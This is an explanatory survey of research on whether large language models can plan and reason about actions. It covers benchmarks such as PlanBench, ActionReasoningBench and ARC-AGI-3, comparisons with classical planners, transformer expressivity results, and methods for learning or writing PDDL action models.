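In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 models to guide a visitor to a library and gave them ten facts about the city, including a building on the verge of collapse and a park full of mimosa in bloom. The models had to decide which facts affected the route, then revise the route when a path closed. Several commercial models consistently scored well. But Oka had already reduced the world to ten facts, so the models only had to sort a short list, whereas R2D1 had no such list to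 work from.

Others argue that models inherit the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces distraction to the formula for attention. If the parts of a text have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of part i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

This weight is never zero, so an irrelevant sentence always has some influence. Small differences in score also become large differences in weight. A sentence that scores two points higher than another gets about seven times the weight, even if it is no more relevant. The formula shows that distraction is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens, because training can push the weight of irrelevant material close to zero.

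Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, describe a failure that seems much like R1's. Walking to a car wash leaves the car at home, even if the distance is short enough to make walking seem sensible. Wu and colleagues found that striking details such as numbers lead models to calculate and overlook unstated requirements. The models could often state the overlooked fact when asked in a different way, just as R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon.

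People make mistakes of this kind too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people have trouble separating a problem's logical structure from its content, and may solve one version but fail another with the same structure. This supports McDermott's view that little human reasoning is deduction. It also means a model's lapses don't prove that it handles relevance in a fundamentally different way from people.

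Language models only partly undermine Fodor's argument. They are computer programs, and they often find relevant information that nobody has marked as relevant, which counts against the idea that no computation could do it. But Fodor's target was computation over sentence-like representations, and the models don't store what they have learned as a list of sentences. Their success therefore doesn't settle whether a machine of the kind McCarthy proposed could have found the few facts it needed.

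## Can language models plan and track change without a logic of action?

Large language models are built without successor state axioms, a search procedure or a store of current facts. If they can still find valid plans and predict the effects of actions, then a machine doesn't need an explicit logic of action to do so. Tests from 2022 to 2024 mostly suggested that they couldn't. The best models have since caught up with leading planners on standard tasks, although they lack a planner's guarantees.

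### "LLMs can't plan"

In *PlanBench* (2022), Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues turned two domains from the International Planning Competition into about 26,000 questions for language models. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. Each prompt described the actions with their preconditions and effects. A planner and a plan validator checked the answers.

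On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34%, and the older InstructGPT-3 for 7%. GPT-4 did no better at predicting the state that a sequence of actions would produce from a given starting state, which it got right 32% of the time. For a program with an action model, prediction is much easier than planning because it requires no search. A single wrong fact makes the whole predicted state incorrect, which may explain part of the low score. Still, the result doesn't suggest that GPT-4 was using anything like an action model.

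In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models approximately retrieve plans they have seen rather than planning. A model spends the same amount of computation on each token (a word or part of a word), however hard the question. Some questions of logic and planning need far more computation than others, so a model that answers at once can't be working out the answer.

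Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, and found that it was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse because it rejected correct ones. Checking a plan is easier than finding one, but they argued that this matters only for a system that reasons.

They also suggested an explanation for the many reports of success. A model can write a sensible outline for a wedding, but nobody executes the outline mechanically, so conflicts between the steps don't show. In their own tests, models guessed executable plans more often when the rules left out some of the ways actions interfere with each other.

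### Renaming the actions

The most striking evidence for retrieval came from a disguised version of the same problems, called Mystery Blocksworld. "Pick up" might become "attack", and "on top of" might become "craves". The logical structure stays the same, so a classical planner isn't affected. These are the results for prompts without a worked example, which Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

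| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems when the prompt explained what each new word stood for.

OpenAI trained o1-preview, a "reasoning model", to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its scores were hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only retrieve. It solved 37% of problems even when random strings replaced all the names, whereas earlier models had solved none. But on 110 larger problems with ordinary names, needing at least 20 steps, it solved only 24%. It was also slow and expensive, taking about 40 seconds for an ordinary problem, compared with a quarter of a second for Fast Downward. *Planning in Strawberry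 Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, describes o1 as an approximate reasoner that generates much better plans than its predecessors but still makes mistakes.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reports similarly mixed results on 93 problems from five competition domains. The two best of the nine models tested, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63%. The models did well on problems about blocks and elevators, but struggled with those about a robot bartender that can hold only one object at a time and must clean each glass before filling it. On average, 73% of the actions in o1's plans were executable, compared with only 14% in Llama 405B's.

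### Indirect effects

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests reasoning about change separately from planning. It uses eight domains from planning competitions and sequences of up to 19 actions. Its six kinds of question cover the properties of one object, the complete state, which actions are possible, the effects of an action, numbers (such as how many actions are possible), and combinations of these.

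GPT-4o answered 60% of the open-ended questions correctly after one action and 57% after 19. Its accuracy varied widely by type of question. After 19 actions, it described the complete state correctly in 76% of cases but answered only about 10% of the numerical questions correctly.

As the sequences got longer, all the models became less accurate on facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected, but stayed steady on facts that actions change directly. This resembles the frame problem, except that the models tend to leave out facts that haven't been mentioned for many steps, rather than lacking a formula.

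Handa and colleagues then added rules that produce indirect effects. For example, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table, so removing one block can make another stable. Some of these dependencies were four levels deep. On open-ended questions about such effects, GPT-4o got none right and o1-preview got 18.4%. The published error margins imply samples of only about 38 questions, of which o1-preview answered seven correctly. On true-or-false versions, where guessing gets half right, GPT-4o scored between 57% and 81% and o1-preview between 71% and 86%, depending on the length of the sequence.

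GPT-4o often didn't mention the added fluents, even though the prompt defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was recalling the published versions of the domains, which don't contain them. That would be the kind of retrieval Kambhampati described. Both models date from 2024, however, so their failures are weak evidence about later models.

### 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test, generating 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and took planners more than a thousand steps.

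Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a plan counted only if the validator VAL accepted it. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced every name.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names replaced |
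|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
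| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the best planner overall. DecStar, which won another, solved 227 tasks, and LAMA, an older planner that such studies often use for comparison, solved 204. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the names in place but none after they were removed.

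Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more Blocksworld tasks after random strings replaced the names, which suggests how much these counts can vary by chance. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than any model solved. Still, a general-purpose text predictor now performs at the level of competition winners, a remarkable change from GPT-3.5, which solved no tasks. This refutes the claim that language models can't plan. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 now have stronger successors.

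The models did best in domains with repetitive plans. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts. Each spanner works only once, but a planner that ignores delete lists in its estimates treats one spanner as enough for every nut. This probably explains why LAMA solved only 15 of these tasks, while GPT-5 and Gemini solved all 45. The planners still did clearly better in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. In Sokoban the agent can push boxes but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

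Random names don't fully disguise a domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never identified the other four domains. It lost a net seven tasks in each group, whereas its score should have fallen much further in the unrecognised domains if recognition explained its success. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its total, so familiar names still helped some models.

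The planners need far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Anyone who already has a PDDL file and needs many plans is much better off using a planner.

### Shorter plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan in their comparison, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal, which always works but can take many unnecessary steps.

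Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at plan length in Blocksworld problems that have a simple formula for the optimum. The task is to dig out certain target blocks and stack them. Every block on top of a target costs two actions to remove, and every target after the first costs two actions to place, so with n targets the shortest plan has

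2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2(n − 1)

actions. For example, if three targets have three, zero and two blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

On problems with about 25 or more targets, LAMA failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans. Gemini 3 Pro found some optimal plans for problems with more than 100. About 58% of its answers in this series were valid and 21% were optimal, although Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans as following the optimum closely. When each tower contained two targets, so that digging one out could disturb the other, about the same share were valid but only 10% were optimal.

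An optimal planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within a 60-second limit. This failure reflects the limits of general-purpose search more than the difficulty of the puzzle, since a short program written for these problems could follow the recipe behind the formula. Gemini seems to have found that recipe without being given it, and to have had no equally good method when the recipe stopped working.

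### How a transformer can track state

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw on information from earlier ones. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text, so the model can perform only a limited number of steps one after another before it produces the next token.

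This limit matters more for some actions than for others. Suppose we know that the robot can carry out a long sequence of actions, and we want to know the final state.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the robot holding the parcel? | Finding the latest PickUp or Drop |
| Is the lamp on, if Toggle is the only action that affects it? | Counting whether the number of Toggles is odd or even |
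| What is the order of five cups after many swaps? | Combining all the swaps in the right order |

Every fluent in the robot's eight-action STRIPS description is like the first question, because each action adds and deletes the same facts in every state. The latest action that affects a fluent therefore determines its value. Attention can handle this pattern easily. According to a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), even a transformer whose attention is restricted to selecting one position at a time can recognise every pattern that first-order logic can define using only the order of the tokens.

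According to the survey, a transformer can also solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with gates for "not", "and", "or" and "most of the inputs are true". Counting Toggles is in this class.

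Tracking the five cups probably isn't in TC⁰. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that the hardest kind of state tracking, which includes the shell game, is complete for the class NC¹, where the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, though nobody had proved it as of August 2026. If they are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. Making the layers wider is unlikely to help, because according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input's length.

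Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined how small transformers deal with such problems in practice. They trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then inspected and altered the models' internal activity. None of the models seemed to simulate the rearrangements one at a time. Instead, they combined neighbouring actions in a hierarchy. With eight actions, the method works like this:

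1. Work out the combined effect of each action and the one before it.
2. Combine these results to cover stretches of four actions.
3. Combine those to cover all eight.

Each round doubles the length of the stretch, so seven rounds are enough for 100 actions. Along the way, the model mostly represents how a stretch of actions would change any starting order, rather than the order at each moment.

Some models first worked out whether the rearrangement took an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible answers. Models that relied on this shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences than models that didn't. Both kinds were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply.

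By this method, 19 actions take only five rounds. Models with many layers have room for that, so the theoretical limit can't explain the failures on ActionReasoningBench. The models probably failed because training hadn't produced a reliable method, which is a less permanent obstacle.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back as input and continue from there, so the number of consecutive steps it can compute grows with the length of its written reasoning. For the five cups, the model can write the new order after each swap, so it only has to apply one swap at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies training on tasks of this kind and notes that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, written steps let a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

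The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes out. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. With polynomially many steps, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, it can carry out any computation.

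In the proofs, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer works out what is on a square when it needs to, rather than storing the tape. It adds up the machine's movements to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. This is much like working out whether the robot is holding the parcel from the latest PickUp or Drop.

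These results answer the argument from constant time per token. That argument holds for a model that replies immediately, but a reasoning model can use more tokens on a harder problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more tokens when random strings replaced the names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

However, the theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may never find that setting. Polynomially many steps also can't be enough for every planning problem unless polynomial time equals PSPACE. No model could write out the plan for the row of a hundred lamps that works like a binary counter, because it is too long.

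### Is there an action model inside?

The prompts in PlanBench and in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues described each action's preconditions and effects. A high score therefore shows that a language model can use such a description, but not that it would have known the preconditions and effects without one. To use the description, the model has to represent the actions somehow, and there is some evidence about how it does so.

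In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with published parameters. They gave it 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of misleading or random names. At first, the model's internal representation of an action named "attack" reflected the word's ordinary meaning. As the model reasoned, its representations of the same action under different names became more similar, and this similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

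The change also improved accuracy, which rose from 33% to as much as 43% when the researchers took representations from late in successful solutions and inserted them early in new ones. So the model builds up something that works like an abstract pick-up action, whatever the action is called. But this representation depends heavily on the words used, whereas a formula's consequences stay the same when its predicates are renamed. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the sets of names, and was worst when the new words suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting.

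*ACPBench* (2024) tests language models on seven kinds of reasoning about actions that planning requires, and a harder version has eight tasks with open-ended answers. Some tasks concern a single step, such as deciding which actions are possible now or what an action will change. Others require considering all possible sequences of actions. A fact is reachable if some sequence of actions makes it true, and it is a landmark if every successful plan must make it true at some point. For example, if the parcel starts in A and the goal is to have it in B, Holding is a landmark.

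*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on the harder version. Two abilities, one local and one for reachability and landmarks, explained the pattern of scores better than a single ability did. The best-fitting statistical model multiplies the chances of success on the two, so a language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second would have an 18% chance of answering correctly. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the local ability but hardly affected the other. Giving the models files to record which states they had explored and where they had reached dead ends generally didn't help either.

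The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not share the weakness. But the result shows how a model could produce good plans without a complete substitute for an action theory. It could work through one promising sequence of actions, updating the facts after each one, and still be unable to identify states that no sequence can reach.

Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. The internal activity therefore contained some relevant information that the judgments didn't reflect. This is evidence of partial knowledge of the domain, though a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

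### What a valid plan leaves unproved

A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if its plans are the best possible by a measure such as length. Language models guarantee none of these properties. A validator makes up for the lack of soundness by rejecting invalid plans.

The other two guarantees are harder to replace. A validator can confirm that a 40-step plan works, but it can't establish whether 30 steps would have been enough. Valmeekam and colleagues also included 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals in their tests of o1-preview. The model identified 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the rest. When the names were replaced with random strings, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

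Classical planners also fall short of their guarantees in practice. Scorpion Maidu is complete, but it left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved within the half-hour limit. LAMA doesn't guarantee that its first plan is the shortest. But a planner that runs out of time returns nothing, and one that finishes an exhaustive search without finding a plan has proved that none exists. Such a proof is useful when we hope there is no plan. If a company wants to know whether an attacker could break into its network, a language model's failure to find a way in is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

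## Can action models be learned, and how are logic and learning combined?

A planner's proof that no plan exists is only as reliable as its action model, which somebody usually has to write by hand. A program can also learn an action model from records of past actions and their results, or by experimenting. Language models can write an action model from an English description, propose plans for another program to check, or write code that speeds up a planner's search.

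### Keeping what always held

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give an algorithm that learns from records of past behaviour. Each record contains the state before an action, the action itself and the state afterwards. For every action, the algorithm starts with no effects and with every possible fact as a precondition, including negated facts such as "the lamp is not on". It then applies two rules to each record:

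- If a fact was false before the action, it isn't a precondition, because the action succeeded without it.
- If a fact was false before the action and true afterwards, it is an effect.

The second rule attributes every change to the action. It therefore assumes inertia, and the learner doesn't have to discover that things otherwise stay as they are.

Suppose the learner receives two examples of the robot picking up the parcel in room A, one with the lamp on and one with it off. A held parcel counts as being in no room, as in the robot's eight STRIPS actions.

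| Records seen | Remaining preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 12 facts (six fluents and their negations) | None |
| Room A, lamp on | RobotAt(A), ¬RobotAt(B), ParcelAt(A), ¬ParcelAt(B), ¬Holding, LampOn | Holding, ¬ParcelAt(A) |
| Room A, lamp off | RobotAt(A), ¬RobotAt(B), ParcelAt(A), ¬ParcelAt(B), ¬Holding | Holding, ¬ParcelAt(A) |

The 12 initial preconditions contradict each other, so the learner at first treats picking up as impossible. The first record removes half of them, and the second removes the one about the lamp. Three of the remaining five aren't in the hand-written table, but they do no harm here because they are true whenever the robot and the parcel are both in A.

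In a third record, the robot picks up the parcel in B. If the learner counts this as the same action, the only precondition left is ¬Holding, and the learned model allows a robot in A to pick up a parcel in B. The robot and the parcel were in the same room in all three records, but no fixed list of facts about A and B can express that. The learner could treat PickUp(A) and PickUp(B) as separate actions, but it would then have to learn the preconditions again for every room.

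The solution is to learn a "lifted" model, which has variables in place of particular objects. The records then describe an action pick-up(?r), where ?r is A in the first two and B in the third. The learner considers only facts about the action's arguments, so the preconditions become robot-at(?r), parcel-at(?r) and not holding. The two records from room A are enough to learn this, and the third is consistent with it.

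### Why the learned model is safe

Juba and colleagues call a learned model safe if, whenever it allows an action, the action is really possible and has exactly the predicted result. Their algorithm always produces a safe model, provided that its assumptions hold. It never removes a real precondition, because a real precondition was true every time the action succeeded. It also never adds a false effect. It can miss an effect, but only if the fact was already true every time the action was used. For example, if the robot has only ever used TurnOn when the lamp was already on, the algorithm records no effect. But it also keeps LampOn as a precondition, so the model allows TurnOn only when the lamp is on, and correctly predicts that the lamp stays on.

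That model is safe but useless for lighting a dark room. In general, a planner using a safe model may fail to find a plan that exists. Juba and colleagues proved that no other safe model consistent with the same records allows more plans, so the only remedy is more records. They also worked out how many are enough. Let N be the number of ways to fill a fluent's places with an action's parameters, added up over all fluents and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems of the same kind if the number of recorded plans is at least

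(1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

In the small example with a truck and a package, N is 6, so 324 recorded plans are enough if ε and δ are both 5%. The number doesn't depend on how many trucks or packages there are. It is a worst-case figure, and in experiments on 12 domains from planning competitions, the algorithm learned the real model from at most two recorded plans.

The learner must see the complete state, actions must be deterministic, and effects can't be conditional. The robot's original table violates the last requirement, because Go(A, B) moves the parcel only if the robot is holding it. Suppose the learner sees one trip with the parcel in the gripper and another with the parcel left behind in A. From the first trip, it adds ParcelAt(B) as an effect, and from the second, it removes Holding from the preconditions. The learned model then predicts that a parcel lying in A follows the robot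 to B. This error can't occur if the fluents are defined so that a held parcel is in no room, so somebody still has to choose the right fluents before learning starts.

### Learning without seeing the states

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, showed how to learn action models without observing states or even knowing which fluents exist. Their program takes only sequences of executed actions as input. It tests hypotheses about which actions change a hidden fluent by checking whether the sequences are consistent with them. As a simplified example, if PickUp and Drop always alternate, there may be a fluent that PickUp makes true and Drop makes false. Two PickUps in a row would count against this hypothesis. The method is sound and complete, and Gösgens and colleagues tested it on standard puzzles with hundreds of thousands of states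 and transitions.

A learner of this kind can find only fluents that affect which actions are possible. In the robot's eight-action description, TurnOn and TurnOff have no preconditions and no other action depends on the lamp. The possible sequences would be the same if there were no lamp, so the learner can't infer from them whether it is on.

STRIPS actions also have more arguments than a real log might record. For example, a log might record "drop" without the room, because the robot's location already determines it. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) describes a learner that infers these missing arguments but requires full states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, extended this to records with only partial information about actions and states, and proved when a learner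 can recover an equivalent model.

According to Juba and colleagues, a 2020 system by Asai and Muise learned a PDDL model from images but offers no safety guarantee, so its plans can include actions that fail.

### Inertia in learned transition models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Some of these programs also learn a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Such programs assume little about the structure of the domain, but their models are neither lifted nor easy to read, as *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* points out.

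A transition model with no structure is a large table. For the robot's six fluents and original five actions, it has 64 × 5 = 320 rows, each giving a complete next state. We can make it much smaller if each fluent's next value depends on only a few things. The lamp's next value depends on the action and on whether the lamp is on now, which takes 10 rows. Holding and each RobotAt fluent also depend only on the action and their own current value, so they take 10 rows each. Each ParcelAt fluent depends on Holding as well, so it takes 20. The total is 80 rows, each giving the next value of one fluent.

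| | One table for whole states | One small table per fluent |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's two rooms | 320 rows | 80 rows |
| With a hundred lamps | About 4 × 10³³ rows | 22,256 rows |

The dependencies are the ones in the successor state axioms, where the right-hand side for LampOn mentions only the action and LampOn itself. Sparse dependence doesn't guarantee inertia, because a lamp that flips at every step, whatever anyone does, also depends only on itself. To capture inertia, a learner also needs a default that each value stays the same. One way to build this into a neural network is to train it to predict the difference between the next state and the current one, so that the correct output is zero for everything the action doesn't change.

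The learner has to find the dependencies in its data, and it can find false ones. If the robot has always turned on the lamp just after dropping the parcel, a network may learn that the lamp depends on the parcel. Small errors also build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a 50-step plan right only about 61% of the time. A correct logical model doesn't build up errors this way, but a transition model can handle noisy sensors and uncertain outcomes, which Juba and colleagues' algorithm can't.

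Some reinforcement learning algorithms have proven performance guarantees. R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, assumes that any action it has rarely tried leads to the greatest possible reward, so it keeps trying unfamiliar actions until it has tried them often enough to estimate their effects. It provably comes close to the best achievable reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, but this guarantee is of little use for a problem with 10³¹ states. R-MAX's optimism suits a video game, where failure does little harm. For a robot that could break something, a better fit is safe learning, which takes the opposite approach and treats an untried action as impossible.

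### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 small video games that test whether an agent can discover rules by acting. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them completed every level.

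The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a good human player completes a level in h moves and the agent takes a moves, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, with h/a capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

The best models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize now lists several models above 97%.

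| Model | Date of result (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between moves | September | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

The setup greatly affects the score. GPT-6.2 got its perfect score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% on the standard one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better when it kept its earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. This makes sense because an agent that loses its reasoning after each move also loses most of what it has worked out about the rules.

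Earlier language models often noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it. In another, it completed the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets. Several action models can fit the same few observations, and winning a level doesn't show which is right.

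By September the best model, GPT-6 Astra, was writing its theories in something close to a logic of action. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. It used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

Others had already built this method into the software around the model. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a language model write its theory of each game as a Python program.

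1. The agent writes functions that predict the next state, recognise the goal and search for a plan.
2. A verifier runs the program on all past moves and checks that it reproduces what the agent saw.
3. The agent rewrites the program to replace special cases with simpler general rules.
4. The agent carries out a plan one move at a time. If the real screen differs from the predicted one, it stops and corrects the program.

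With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the public games are easier than the private ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues later reached about 99% on the same games with stronger models and a similar method (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

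*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model on a single graphics card and saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. The agent scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without internet access. Frieder credits many design choices for this result, including the files.

### Writing PDDL for a planner

If a person can describe the task in words, a language model can translate the description into PDDL for a planner to solve. In LLM+P, a system from 2023, a person supplies the domain file and the model writes only the problem file. A planner then solves the problem, and the model translates the plan back into English. LLM+P produced optimal plans for most test problems, while the language model alone failed on most of them. A typical LLM+P failure was a problem file that left out a fact about the starting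 state, which made the problem unsolvable.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write the domain file as well. One model turns the English description into a structured list of goals and constraints, and then into PDDL. A planner tries to solve it, and a validator reports any errors. The model then chooses a specialised language model to make a repair, such as fixing the syntax or restoring a constraint that the translation left out. This repair step can run up to four times.

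A revised version of the paper gives these success rates on four sets of PlanBench problems.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

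The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini's. GPT-5.4's results without the planner are suspiciously low, though, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same problems. Something about how GPT-5.4 ran probably held it back. La Malfa and colleagues also used a language model instead of a validator to judge the answers, and repeated judgments of the same results differed by up to 12 percentage points.

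Translating problems into PDDL can also lower the success rate. On hard problems from Sokoban, the box-pushing game, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone but only 20% when it had to use PDDL. The system also gave strong models little or no benefit on scheduling tasks, such as fitting a trip around the available flights. Some of the low scheduling scores arose because the benchmark counted a travel day as a day in both cities.

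The most worrying failure is a PDDL file that is correct in form but describes the wrong problem. Suppose the model leaves parcel-at(?r) out of the preconditions for picking up. If the robot is in A and the parcel is in B, the robot really has to go to B and pick it up there. But the planner returns a one-step plan in which the robot picks up the parcel from A, and a validator using the same file accepts it. The mistake affects the plan because the planner searches for an easy way to reach the goal, and a missing precondition often provides one.

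### Proposing plans for a checker

In the LLM-Modulo framework, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model searches for a plan by proposing candidates, and a set of checking programs examines each one. If a checker finds that the third action isn't possible, for example, the system adds this error to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop ends when every checker accepts a plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

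When a checker tests a language model's plans against an action model, any plan that passes is valid under that action model, however unreliable the language model is. But the checker can't supply a good plan if the language model never proposes one. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that, with up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, but only about 10% when the problems were disguised with misleading names.

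The 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 solved about 34% of such problems at the first attempt. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems (1 − 0.66¹⁵). The shortfall suggests that the failures were concentrated on harder problems, where repeated attempts and feedback helped much less.

### Writing heuristics for a search

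A language model can also help a planner by writing its heuristic, the function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, rather than the action model or the plan. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models for heuristics written in Python. For each domain, they sent the same prompt 25 times, with the PDDL domain, two example tasks and sample heuristics for other domains. They tried all 25 programs on small training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used this program on much larger tasks.

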